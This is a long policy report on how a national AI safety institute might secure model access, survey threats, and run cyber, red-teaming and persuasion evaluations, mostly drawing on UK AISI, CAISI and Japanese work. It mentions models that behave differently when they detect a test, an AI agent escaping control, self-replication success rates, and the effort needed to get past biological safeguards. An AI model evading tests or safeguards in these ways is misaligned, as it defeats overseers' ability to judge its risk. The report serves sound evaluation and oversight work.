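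To assess misuse properly, evaluators need access to two versions of the same model. They can test the version with fewer safeguards to find out how much harm misuse could cause, and the version meant for release to see how hard that misuse would be.

Internal information about a model matters most when studying the risk of loss of control. UK AISI studies whether models recognise that they are being tested and change their behaviour. A tester who sees only a model's answers may be unable to tell whether it always behaves well or does so only when it detects a test. Knowing how the developer trained the model, or being able to examine its internal workings, would help.

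Britain appears to have less access than it expected. The first progress report, quoted in *[Linkpost] Frontier AI Taskforce*, said that the companies had committed to "deep model access" so that researchers would not be constrained in their evaluations. In May 2026 The Indian Express reported that the institute's researchers received no information about how the leading models are trained. The companies never defined "deep", so they may not have broken any promise. An institute negotiating now should list the documents and technical permissions it wants.

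### Time, publication and secrets

Testers also need enough time, though the founding paper set no minimum. UK AISI published its findings on the first Mythos model six days after Anthropic announced it, which was quick enough to be useful to security experts around the world. But the institute has warned that tests using little computing power can mislead, because a model that fails with a small amount may succeed with more. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) summarises the institute's advice that readers should always consider how much computing power a test used, because "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

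An institute should ask the developer for a fixed period of access to the model, starting on the day the connection works, and for more time if the developer changes the model substantially. It should also settle who pays for the computing. If the institute has only a few days, it should list in its report the tests it had to leave out.

A developer won't want the institute to publish a report that teaches people how to break its model's safeguards, and the institute shouldn't want that either. A sensible rule would let the developer correct factual errors and ask for a delay while it fixes a dangerous weakness, but not veto the conclusions.

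Such a rule does not stop the institute's own government from blocking publication. In June 2026 White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the administration put a new executive order into effect, according to people familiar with the matter quoted by Hindustan Times. The officials had already made CAISI remove from its website an announcement of its agreements with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company.

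Britain is less strict, but not fully open. In January 2026 a member of parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute early access to their latest models, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. AI minister Kanishka Narayan replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on models under test, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Yet in June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had seen Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If ministers announce access only when the institute has it, parliament can't easily tell when the institute loses it. Ministers could publish a yearly list of the developers that gave early access and those that refused, without describing any test.

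The institute also has secrets to protect. If a model runs on the developer's computers, the developer may be able to read the testers' questions, and a precise question about a nerve agent can reveal what a government knows. The agreement should restrict what the developer records and who can see it. For the most sensitive questions, testers need a copy of the model inside a secure government facility, and few developers will readily provide one.

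### The dispute of autumn 2026

On 9 September, LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, from UK AISI. De Zoete confirmed the lack of access that month in a letter to a parliamentary committee. According to The Indian Express, he wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

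On 24 September Politico reported a wider restriction, a White House request that OpenAI and Anthropic hold new models back from the British testers until the US government had reviewed them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* attributes Politico's report to two unnamed sources, a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, the official said that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure first, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment.

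The official's claim is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's description of the request as a change of policy. Both could be true if American testers had always gone first but the British had previously had a shorter wait. UK AISI certainly did not have Mythos 5.1. The timing makes it plausible that Anthropic withheld the model because of the White House's request, but this is an inference.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had reversed its request. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* notes that the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* repeats the Telegraph's explanation that Narayan had lobbied for the change.

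The next day Narayan said on the record that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon. This was limited confirmation, because Gemini is Google's model and the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Narayan did not give a full list or mention Mythos 5.1, and ministers had never confirmed a general loss of access.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the two newspaper reports. The institute had lacked access to Mythos 5.1 since at least 9 September, so it went without that model for more than a month and may still not have it.

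### Remedies for a country without a leading developer

Britain lost access to an important model despite having the best-funded institute of this kind, long-standing relationships with AI companies and a close alliance with Washington. Most countries will start with fewer advantages. They can improve their position in four ways, none of which replaces the others.

#### Legislation

The British government has considered making tests compulsory. ITPro's *Reports* says Narayan stated in August that ministers would look at regulation if it seemed the best way to protect the public. In September the government refused to support a bill banning superintelligent AI but left room for narrower national security measures, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends a short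 law on frontier AI that leaves details such as model access to rules that are easier to update. The law would not make the AI Security Institute a regulator.

A law could require any company that sells a model in the country to submit it for testing first. A company whose relations with the institute had worsened could then no longer refuse testing, and the institute could plan its work. But the law would not cover models that the company doesn't sell in the country. Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations, so a rule tied to the British market would probably not have covered it. A British law also can't release an American company from an American order. If the two conflicted, the company might leave the smaller market.

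#### A treaty or bilateral deal

Only an agreement with the developer's own government deals with that problem directly, and a general declaration of friendship isn't enough. In September 2025 Britain and the United States committed to closer work between their institutes, including staff exchanges, but the White House still made its request a year later.

An episode from June 2026 suggests more useful terms. The US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. Two weeks later, the department let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). A US ally could ask for its institute to be on any such list from the start. It could also agree to let American testers go first in exchange for a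 deadline by which its own testers get the model. The US government could still suspend the deal, but it would have to do so openly rather than through a quiet request to two companies.

A treaty could help countries that have no special relationship with the United States. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 group of the largest economies to sign a "Manchester compact" in November 2027 that includes oversight by independent experts, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. The compact would secure shared principles at most, and only after several more generations of models have come out. President Trump has already dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", and a treaty without the United States would leave out the government that matters most for access.

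#### Buying ordinary access

Any institute can open a paid account on the day a model goes on sale. It needs no special agreement with the developer, can choose its own questions, and tests the same product that the country's citizens and companies use. This is enough to check how a model behaves in the national language or whether its safeguards fail when users try to get around them.

Ordinary paid access won't give the institute early warning, a version with fewer safeguards or any model that the developer keeps for selected customers. The institute has to check that the terms of service allow it to attack the product. Paying customers can also lose access. The June export controls led Anthropic to disable its Mythos-class models days after their release, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*.

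#### Working on open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters. Once an institute has downloaded it, no company or foreign government can take it back. On their own computers, testers can remove the model's safeguards, examine its internal workings and ask it classified questions.

The newest closed models remain out of reach, but open models are catching up in at least one important field. The AI Security Institute found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Tests on open models therefore come too late to warn about the most advanced system, but they show what criminals can run without permission. The cyber results may not show how far behind open models are in biology or persuasion.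 Developers of open models may also have published little about their training data.

For a country with no leading AI developer and a modest budget, open-weight models and paid accounts are the best place to start, because its institute can count on having models to test in the first year. The institute can then offer partner institutes its own results when it asks them or a developer for early access. Starting this way also means that the first technical hires should be engineers who can run large models on the institute's own machines.

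## Surveying technologies and threats

A survey of technologies and threats needs no special access to models, so a new institute can start one with its first few analysts. The results should help ministers decide where to direct money and attention, and help the institute's testers decide what to test. The planning papers for ICETS set out a full procedure.

### The Japanese procedure

In March 2024 the Cabinet Office planned the coming year's trial research as four linked studies, with one lead contractor to manage them.

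| Study | Takes in | Hands on |
|---|---|---|
| Needs | Public documents on Japanese policy, plus threats and policies abroad | A list of problems that ministries need to solve |
| Technologies | Mainly public sources on current research | A long list of technologies, each rated for maturity, supply chain, market size and international competitiveness |
| International situation | Comparisons of Japan with other countries, trends and major uncertainties | Several scenarios, with the risks and opportunities in each |
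| Integrated analysis | The results of the other three, in a common dataset | A short list of important technologies, with policy options |

The needs study covers more than what ministries ask for. The contractors also hoped that looking at threats and policies abroad would reveal needs that Japanese officials had not yet noticed. The Cabinet Office wanted the process to produce policy options that would "hit home" with the government.

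The integrated analysis depends on work by other teams. In fiscal 2023, Chuo University did the needs study and the integrated analysis, while other contractors studied technologies and the international situation. If one team lists "phishing" as a threat and another lists "email authentication" as a technology, someone has to connect the two. The teams should therefore agree on categories and a data format before they start.

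They should also show ministries a draft while there is time to change it. During the earlier trial, the researchers briefed almost every ministry concerned in October 2022 and again in February 2023. According to the Cabinet Office, the researchers tried to work the comments into their final report.

### From 129 research fields to a long list

By March 2025 the contractors were trying out the method on AI, cybersecurity, quantum technology, food security and energy. Meanwhile, JST's strategy centre went through 129 research fields to draw up the long list. It linked them to 20 technology areas that the Cabinet Office had already published, one of which was AI and machine learning. A progress report from the Cabinet Office describes the steps:

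1. Calculate countries' shares of the papers, most-cited papers and patents in each field from 2014 to 2023, and convert the shares into scores from 1 to 5.
2. Score each field from 1 to 5 on qualities such as novelty, breadth of use, military as well as civilian use, public benefit and Japan's self-reliance.
3. Pick out the 20 or so fields with the highest scores on each measure, or the lowest scores for self-reliance.
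4. Combine the measures. A field with high potential impact can go on the list because Japan is strong in it, or because Japan depends too much on other countries for it.

In 2022 the centre had used only three criteria, but it replaced them with seven after finding that they mixed up different questions. One combined military use with general usefulness. Another combined self-reliance in research with self-reliance in supply chains, although a country can have excellent laboratories and still import every component. Any institute that scores technologies should check that each criterion measures only one thing, because a score that combines two is hard to interpret.

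### Trends, scenarios and a choice of action

A scenario describes one possible future in enough detail for planners to test a policy against it. For the cybersecurity study, the contractors began with four current threats: military rivalry in cyberspace, "grey-zone" operations that stop short of war, attacks on critical infrastructure, and crime against individuals and small firms. They then listed trends that could change those threats over the next five to ten years, and rated the likelihood and impact of each as high, medium or low.

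Next they separated the trends that every scenario would assume from those that would differ between scenarios. For instance, planners might assume an ageing population throughout, but let international cooperation collapse in one scenario and deepen in another. The plan was then to estimate how badly each threat would hurt Japan in each scenario. A technology that helps in every scenario is a safer investment than one that helps in only one.

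The contractors identified 29 cybersecurity technologies worth watching. For each technology in a study, they meant to recommend one of three actions:

- **Own:** Japan leads the work from research to commercial use. This is for technologies of very high military or economic importance, or important ones in which Japan is already very strong.
- **Collaborate:** Japan works with allies because it has something to offer but can't dominate the field alone.
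- **Access:** Japan buys or licenses the technology because an ally already dominates it, or because more spending would not improve Japan's position.

The categories also depend on which countries lead in a technology. If Japan is weak in a technology that an unfriendly country dominates, the contractors may recommend working with allies rather than buying it.

An AI safety institute that copies the AI study should make one change and start with the harm that AI could do. The study's contractors defined "threats" as problems that AI could help solve, and planned to analyse AI's own risks separately. That definition suits a body looking for technologies to fund.

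### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose an institute has to rank four threats. It scores each from 1 to 5 for the harm it would cause, its likelihood over the next five years, and its neglect, meaning how little other public bodies are doing about it. The threats, scores and weights in this table are invented.

| Threat | Harm | Likelihood | Neglect | Total if likelihood counts most | Total if harm counts most |
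|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted attacks on hospital networks | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3.6 (first) | 3.6 (second) |
| Help with designing a pathogen | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2.8 (fourth) | 4.0 (first) |
| Fraud with cloned voices | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3.5 (second) | 2.6 (fourth) |
| An AI agent in a public service escapes control | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.2 (third) | 3.2 (third) |

The first total weights harm at 30%, likelihood at 50% and neglect at 20%. For the pathogen, that gives 0.3 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.8. The second total weights them at 60%, 20% and 20%, which gives 0.6 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 4.0.

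The pathogen moves from last place to first without any new evidence. If the weight for neglect stays at 20%, the pathogen ranks first once the weight for harm passes 50%. An institute should publish that threshold with the list so that ministers can see that the order depends on how much they care about rare disasters, which is a political judgement they are entitled to make.

The 1-to-5 scale is a bigger problem than the weights. A pandemic could kill millions of people, yet it scores only one point higher for harm here than an attack on hospitals. Multiplying harm by likelihood doesn't help, because it uses the same compressed scale and gives the hospital attacks 16 and the pathogen 5. To compare expected losses, the institute needs actual probabilities and estimates of harm in real units, such as deaths or money. Simple scores are good enough for deciding which ten threats out of a hundred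 deserve that extra work.

### Horizon scanning

Horizon scanning is the systematic collection of early signs of new technologies and threats. It is meant to keep the think tank's list of threats complete, because only threats on the list can be scored.

Every five years, Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy combines horizon scanning with three other methods, as Kyakkan Nippon's *Coexistence by Melting and Crossing Boundaries* (2026) explains. The institute asks young people and other citizens what future they want. It runs a Delphi survey, in which experts typically answer the same questions more than once and see a summary of the other answers between rounds. It also builds scenarios, this time of Japanese society in 2050. This approach suits long-term science policy, but the work took three fiscal years and the report came out a year later, in March 2026, when some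 of the early signs in it could have been almost four years old.

UK AISI scans for a narrower purpose, to keep its own research priorities up to date. According to its *Our Research Agenda* (May 2025), it looks for risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that the most advanced AI makes worse, and that a government body is well placed to reduce. It collects views from across government, society and the security services, and expects its list of risks to change.

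In May 2025 UK AISI described AI-generated child sexual abuse material as an area it was starting to explore. By December it had published its approach to the problem, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*. A technical institute can also investigate early signs of a threat by experiment. In October 2026 UK AISI reported testing whether AI coding agents could rebuild published biological tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools will offer less protection.

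### Pooling two years of test results

A testing institute's own results are useful material for a survey. Until December 2025, UK AISI shared its results mainly with government and AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says the aim of publishing them is to cut through "hype and misinformation" about what AI can do.

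UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on research into more than 30 systems and focuses on language models released between 2022 and October 2025. The institute usually plotted results by model release date and drew a line through the best score so far. Because this line can never fall, it shows the frontier well but is a poor guide to how a typical model behaves. The institute did not name individual models or companies.

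| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Success on cyber tasks for someone with 1–3 years' experience | Under 9% (late 2023) | 50% (2025) |
| Success on software tasks that take an expert at least an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% (mid-2025) |
| Success on simplified self-replication tasks | Under 5% (early 2023) | Over 60% (summer 2025) |
| Expert time needed to get round safeguards against biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, on a model released six months later |

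The first three rows show models becoming more capable. The last row shows better protection, but only in a heavily defended area and for some companies' models. The institute found almost no connection between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack. Protection depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into it.

The report also includes surveys and experiments with people. In one survey of 2,028 people in Britain, a third had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year, which tests of a model alone could not have shown.

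UK AISI warns that it may underestimate what models can do, because it often can't fine-tune them and doesn't always give them the best tools or as much computing power as they could use. It may also overestimate their abilities, because success in a controlled test may not carry over to the real world. The institute doesn't estimate how far these two errors cancel out, so the direction of its trends is more reliable than any single percentage.

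### Turning scores into months

Governments want to know how soon anyone will be able to download the abilities of today's best closed models. In July 2026 the institute measured how far open-weight models had fallen behind, in UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It gave an open model the same tests as earlier closed models, found the leading closed model with a similar score, and counted the months between their release dates:

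lag = release date of the open model − release date of the closed model it matches

GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, came out in June 2026. On 70 short cyber tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February, so it lagged by four months. On the simulated 32-step attack that Mythos had completed, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model from November 2025.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model for comparison | Lag |
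|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex: similar | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated attack | Claude Opus 4.5: similar | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5: similar | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated attack | Claude Sonnet 4.5: better than V4-Pro | More than 7 months |

The last figure is an inference. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading cyber model even then. The study's headline range of four to seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. UK AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence, because it has fewer of them and can't tell whether a model stopped because it lacked hacking skill or couldn't sustain a long plan.

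A lag of four months measures time, so it can exist alongside a large difference in scores. Mythos Preview came out in April 2026, two months before GLM-5.2. On a test of building attacks from known software flaws, Mythos Preview reached 57% of the possible targets and GLM-5.2 only 21%, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The lag is based only on cases where open models have already caught up, so no one can calculate how many months they are behind Mythos Preview until one of them matches it.

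A model's lag on cyber tasks can also differ from its lag on other abilities. CAISI agreed with UK AISI that GLM-5.2 was similar to Opus 4.6 at cyber tasks, but judged its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. That put it four months behind on cyber and six months behind overall. UK AISI's Trends Report had found gaps of four months on one general index and up to eight months on a measure of longer tasks. It suggested that developers of open models may concentrate on popular tests, or that their models may struggle more with long tasks.

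Price matters as well as ability. At advertised prices, a long attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. A criminal who needs many attempts might prefer V4-Pro even though it is weaker.

### Surveying harm to people

Besides testing what AI could do, an institute needs to find out how AI is affecting people. In October 2025 Japan AISI had the security company NRI SecureTechnologies survey the concrete threats that AI systems pose to society. Japan AISI's *Release of the Report on the Specific Influence on AI Safety* (2025) explains that the institute wanted to use the results to plan its future work, including revisions to its guides on evaluating AI and on red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses).

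Testers tend to keep measuring what they already know how to measure, and they can learn from surveys of harm what they have missed. But these surveys are poor at warning of rare disasters, because a threat that has never happened leaves no cases to study. They also miss victims who don't report what happened or never learn that AI was involved. An institute should therefore compare a survey of harm with its test results and look for mismatches, such as many people losing money to cloned voices while nobody is testing voice models.

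### Bringing together other people's evidence

An institute can also survey others' published research. The largest example is the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. UK AISI coordinated the interim edition of May 2024 and describes it as covering AI progress, risks and areas of disagreement.

The second full edition came out in February 2026, with contributions from more than 100 experts. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to an advisory panel, which comments on drafts, but the writers control the content. Governments can therefore point out errors and gaps without having to agree on every sentence, and supporting the report doesn't commit them to a policy.

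Where experts disagree, the writers describe the main positions and the evidence behind them instead of averaging the opinions into one. On loss of control, for example, some experts find the danger implausible and others take it very seriously. A minister who read only that the risk was "moderate" would not learn that the experts were divided.

It makes more sense for most institutes to use this report than to repeat its work. A small team can add a few pages on what the findings mean for its own country's hospitals or banks, and on any models released since the report was written. It can also handle disagreement in its own surveys the way the report does.

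### How surveys go wrong

#### Results that are already out of date

The Trends Report rightly described its results as a snapshot. It found that models still struggled with realistic multi-stage cyberattacks, but four months later Mythos Preview completed the 32-step simulation. The report also estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months, and called this an upper bound. By May 2026 UK AISI reported that progress had sped up and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends.

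The quickest way to check whether a survey is out of date is to find the newest model or data in it and see what has come out since. The date on the cover is not enough. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July 2026 but gives Z.ai's market value on 17 July, so someone must have changed the text later or dated it wrongly. In the Japanese long-list study, the data on papers and patents ended in 2023, more than a year before the progress report. The data also covered ten years, so much of the evidence on AI came from before modern chatbots. Institutes should print the date of the newest evidence on the first page and name the findings that a new model could overturn.

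#### Too much reliance on open sources

Public sources are cheap and easy to share, but they over-represent subjects that people publish about. AI companies, armies and criminals keep many of their best methods secret. A country's share of published papers may therefore be a poor measure of its position in frontier AI.

To check whether reliance on public documents has distorted a survey, the institute can count how many of the survey's main findings draw on other sources, such as interviews, unpublished data or the institute's own tests. It can then ask an official with access to secret information to read the draft and say whether anything important is wrong or missing, without revealing the secret information. If something is, the institute needs staff with clearance for that subject.

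#### Developers' figures taken on trust

Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability lay between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI tested the model on its own unpublished programming tasks and found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 was 12 percentage points behind Opus 4.8 on a well-known public test and 19 points behind on CAISI's private test. The two tests differ in other ways, but a smaller gap on the public test is to be expected when a developer has prepared for that test or its questions have leaked into the training data.

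Some figures from developers are accurate. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's results on two public tests of science and mathematics. But Z.ai had published no figures for cyber ability or safeguards, and readers can easily overlook such omissions. A survey should state who measured each number and whether anyone else has repeated the test.

The same caution applies to consultants. Boston Consulting Group's slides for the Japanese project end with a notice that the company had not independently verified the data it used. Such notices are routine, but they leave the checking to the client, and a client that hired consultants because it lacked expertise may not be able to do it.

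#### Forecasts without probabilities

In the Japanese cybersecurity study, the contractors rated the arrival of artificial general intelligence as low-likelihood and high-impact. "Low" could mean a 1% chance or a 20% chance, which would require very different preparations. The rating also can't be proved wrong, because unlikely things sometimes happen.

UK AISI states that its Trends Report is not a forecast. That is honest, but ministers have to plan, so they will extrapolate from the trends themselves. The institute comes close to forecasting in its study of open-weight models. It says the future gap between open and closed models is uncertain, but concludes that defenders have only a short window before today's best cyber abilities may become available without the same safeguards. A probability and a date would make that warning more useful.

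A forecast is vague if two readers, asked separately what percentage it implies, give answers as far apart as 5% and 30%. A usable forecast names an event, a deadline and a probability. An example is a 60% chance that, by the end of 2027, UK AISI will report that an open-weight model has completed the 32-step attack in at least half its attempts.

The institute can then score its record. The Brier score, a common method, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event above happens, the institute's 60% forecast scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16, while a 10% forecast would have scored 0.81. A single result proves little, but after several dozen forecasts the institute can check whether events it calls 60% likely happen about 60% of the time.

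## Testing AI models and running experiments

An institute can learn from a survey that AI might help someone break into a company's network, but it has to let a model try to find out how far the model would get. UK AISI does this with a simulated 32-step attack, which Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete. It is a good test to follow from start to finish because UK AISI has published most of the details and American testers have since used the same simulation.

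### One evaluation from start to finish

#### Choosing a threat and building the tasks

Testers need a specific threat with an attacker, a target and an outcome. "AI and cybercrime" is too broad to test, but they can test whether an AI agent that already has access to a company's network can take over the rest of it without human help.

Testers can assess a model's cyber skills separately or test a whole attack. Capture-the-flag challenges are short exercises in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. These exercises are cheap and easy to mark, but a real attack requires chaining dozens of steps together, and a model that can do each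 step may still fail to complete the whole sequence.

The institute therefore built "The Last Ones", a cyber range, or simulated network for practising attacks. It is small, with four subnets and about 20 machines, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The attack has 32 steps, from looking around the network to controlling all of it.

Chemistry needs a different kind of task, because the same question can come from a student or from someone who wants to poison people. The company Scale AI worked with CAISI on DualChem, a set of 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the best of roughly 30 models answered about 67% correctly. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, argued that governments need tests that models have never seen.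 His company sells such tests, but CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 support his argument. The model fell further behind its American rival on a private programming test than on a public one.

#### Setting a human baseline

A model's score is hard to interpret without knowing how people would do on the same task. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, but this doesn't show how many experts would finish at all. A better baseline would measure both how long people take and how often they fail. To test whether AI helps beginners, the institute also needs to compare a group of beginners who have the model with a similar group who don't.

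UK AISI timed experts on more than a third of its shorter cyber tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. This lets it describe a model's ability by how long the tasks it can complete would take an expert. For example, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. But only six of the tasks take eight hours or more, and few people have been timed on them. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so these tasks can no longer measure the upper limit of its ability.

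#### Fixing the conditions

Before the first attempt, testers should write down the exact version of the model, its tools and instructions, where the model starts, what counts as success, and whether the developer's safeguards are on. They should also set a limit on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at the range. Mythos Preview was still making progress near that limit, so a higher limit would probably have improved its score.

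A low token limit can be useful too. UK AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens on its shorter tasks so it can compare new models with old ones, and accepts that this understates what the new ones can do. An institute that wants to know both how fast models are improving and how dangerous the newest one is may need to test with two limits, one low and one high.

#### Repeating the attempt

AI models don't behave the same way each time, so one attempt proves little. UK AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts in April 2026 and reported ten attempts by a newer version in May. The intervals in this table are calculated from the published counts.

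| Model | Reported | Completed | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |

These are Wilson intervals, which work better than the simplest textbook method when there are few attempts. If p is the share of successes, n the number of attempts and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the two ends of the interval are:

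(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For three successes in ten, the 95% interval is (0.492 ± 0.343) ÷ 1.384, or 11% to 60%. For six in ten, it is (0.792 ± 0.359) ÷ 1.384, or 31% to 83%. If testers repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

The newer version succeeded six times and the older version three, but these runs alone don't establish that the newer one was better. Two versions can differ even when their intervals overlap, so it helps to compare them directly. Together they succeeded nine times in 20 attempts. If they were equally capable, chance would split those nine successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time (by Fisher's exact test).

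Testers would need more than 40 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 30% to 60%. A long attempt with an Opus model costs about $85, so the whole test would cost about $7,000. A well-funded institute could afford it even if Mythos costs several times as much, so time with the model is more likely to be the limit.

The newer version also did better on UK AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", completing it in three of ten attempts, while the first version never did. Average progress is also worth reporting, because it uses information from failed attempts. On The Last Ones, the first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16. But the steps are not equally hard, and an attacker who stops at step 22 has not taken over the network.

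#### Interpreting the result

UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had access. It said that it could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The range makes an attack easier in several ways:

| In the range | On a well-defended network |
|---|---|
| The model starts with access | An attacker has to get in first |
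| Nobody is defending the network | Staff can cut off an intruder and repair weaknesses during the attack |
| Setting off an alarm costs nothing | An alarm can end the attack |
| The designers built in a route to full control | There may be no such route, or none that an attacker can find in time |

A failed attempt needs to be interpreted as carefully as a successful one. Cooling Tower simulates a network that controls industrial equipment, but the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the part used for ordinary office computing. Its failure therefore showed little about whether it could attack industrial equipment.

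RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends adding active defenders to such tests, partly because the strongest models may soon complete all the undefended ranges. UK AISI plans to do this. Until then, its results show what a model could do to a neglected network, which is still useful because many organisations have one.

#### Reporting it

The report should give the test conditions alongside the score and separate the observation ("three completions in ten") from the inference ("could attack a small company"). It should also compare the model with its rivals. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. On The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 completed as many attempts as the first version of Mythos Preview. This doesn't make Mythos less dangerous, so a government worried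 about one model should worry about both.

### Red teaming

To red-team an AI model, testers usually try to get help that its safeguards should block. The team agrees in advance which outcomes count as failures, how skilled the imagined attacker is and how long the attempt may last. An expert then checks whether any answers would be useful to an attacker, since a model can produce nonsense that sounds dangerous. After the developer fixes a weakness, the team tests again.

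Testing can prove that a model has a weakness but not that it has none, because another team, or the same team with more time, might find one. Testers should therefore report the effort they spent, such as the hours UK AISI's experts needed to get round biological safeguards.

Some models have few safeguards to get round. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did not refuse to attempt cyberattacks when British and American testers told it to. In the DualChem tests, models often identified that a chemistry question could serve a harmful purpose and answered it anyway. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

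### Experiments on people

Testers can't measure persuasion from a model's answers alone, because the effect is on the person reading them. UK AISI and Oxford University ran four persuasion experiments with 6,923 members of the public and 295 human persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues published the results in June 2026 as *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, and later added a follow-up survey.

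In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers randomly assigned them to a human persuader or an AI system without telling them which. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how far each group of persuaders moved opinions compared with the control group.

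| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | The issues a week in advance | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | About three hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Choice of issues, about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 43 | About eight more hours, with a tool showing what the AI would have written | 9.7 |
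| AI systems | 6 models | Instructions to use facts and information | About 13 |

The comparison somewhat favoured the human experts, who could win prizes of up to £1,000, but none of them clearly did better than the AI average.

The researchers then limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Normally it wrote almost 300 words at once, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. Under the limit, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants could barely tell when their partner was making things up. These findings are more useful to a ministry than the headline result because they point to the accuracy of what chatbots tell people as something to monitor.

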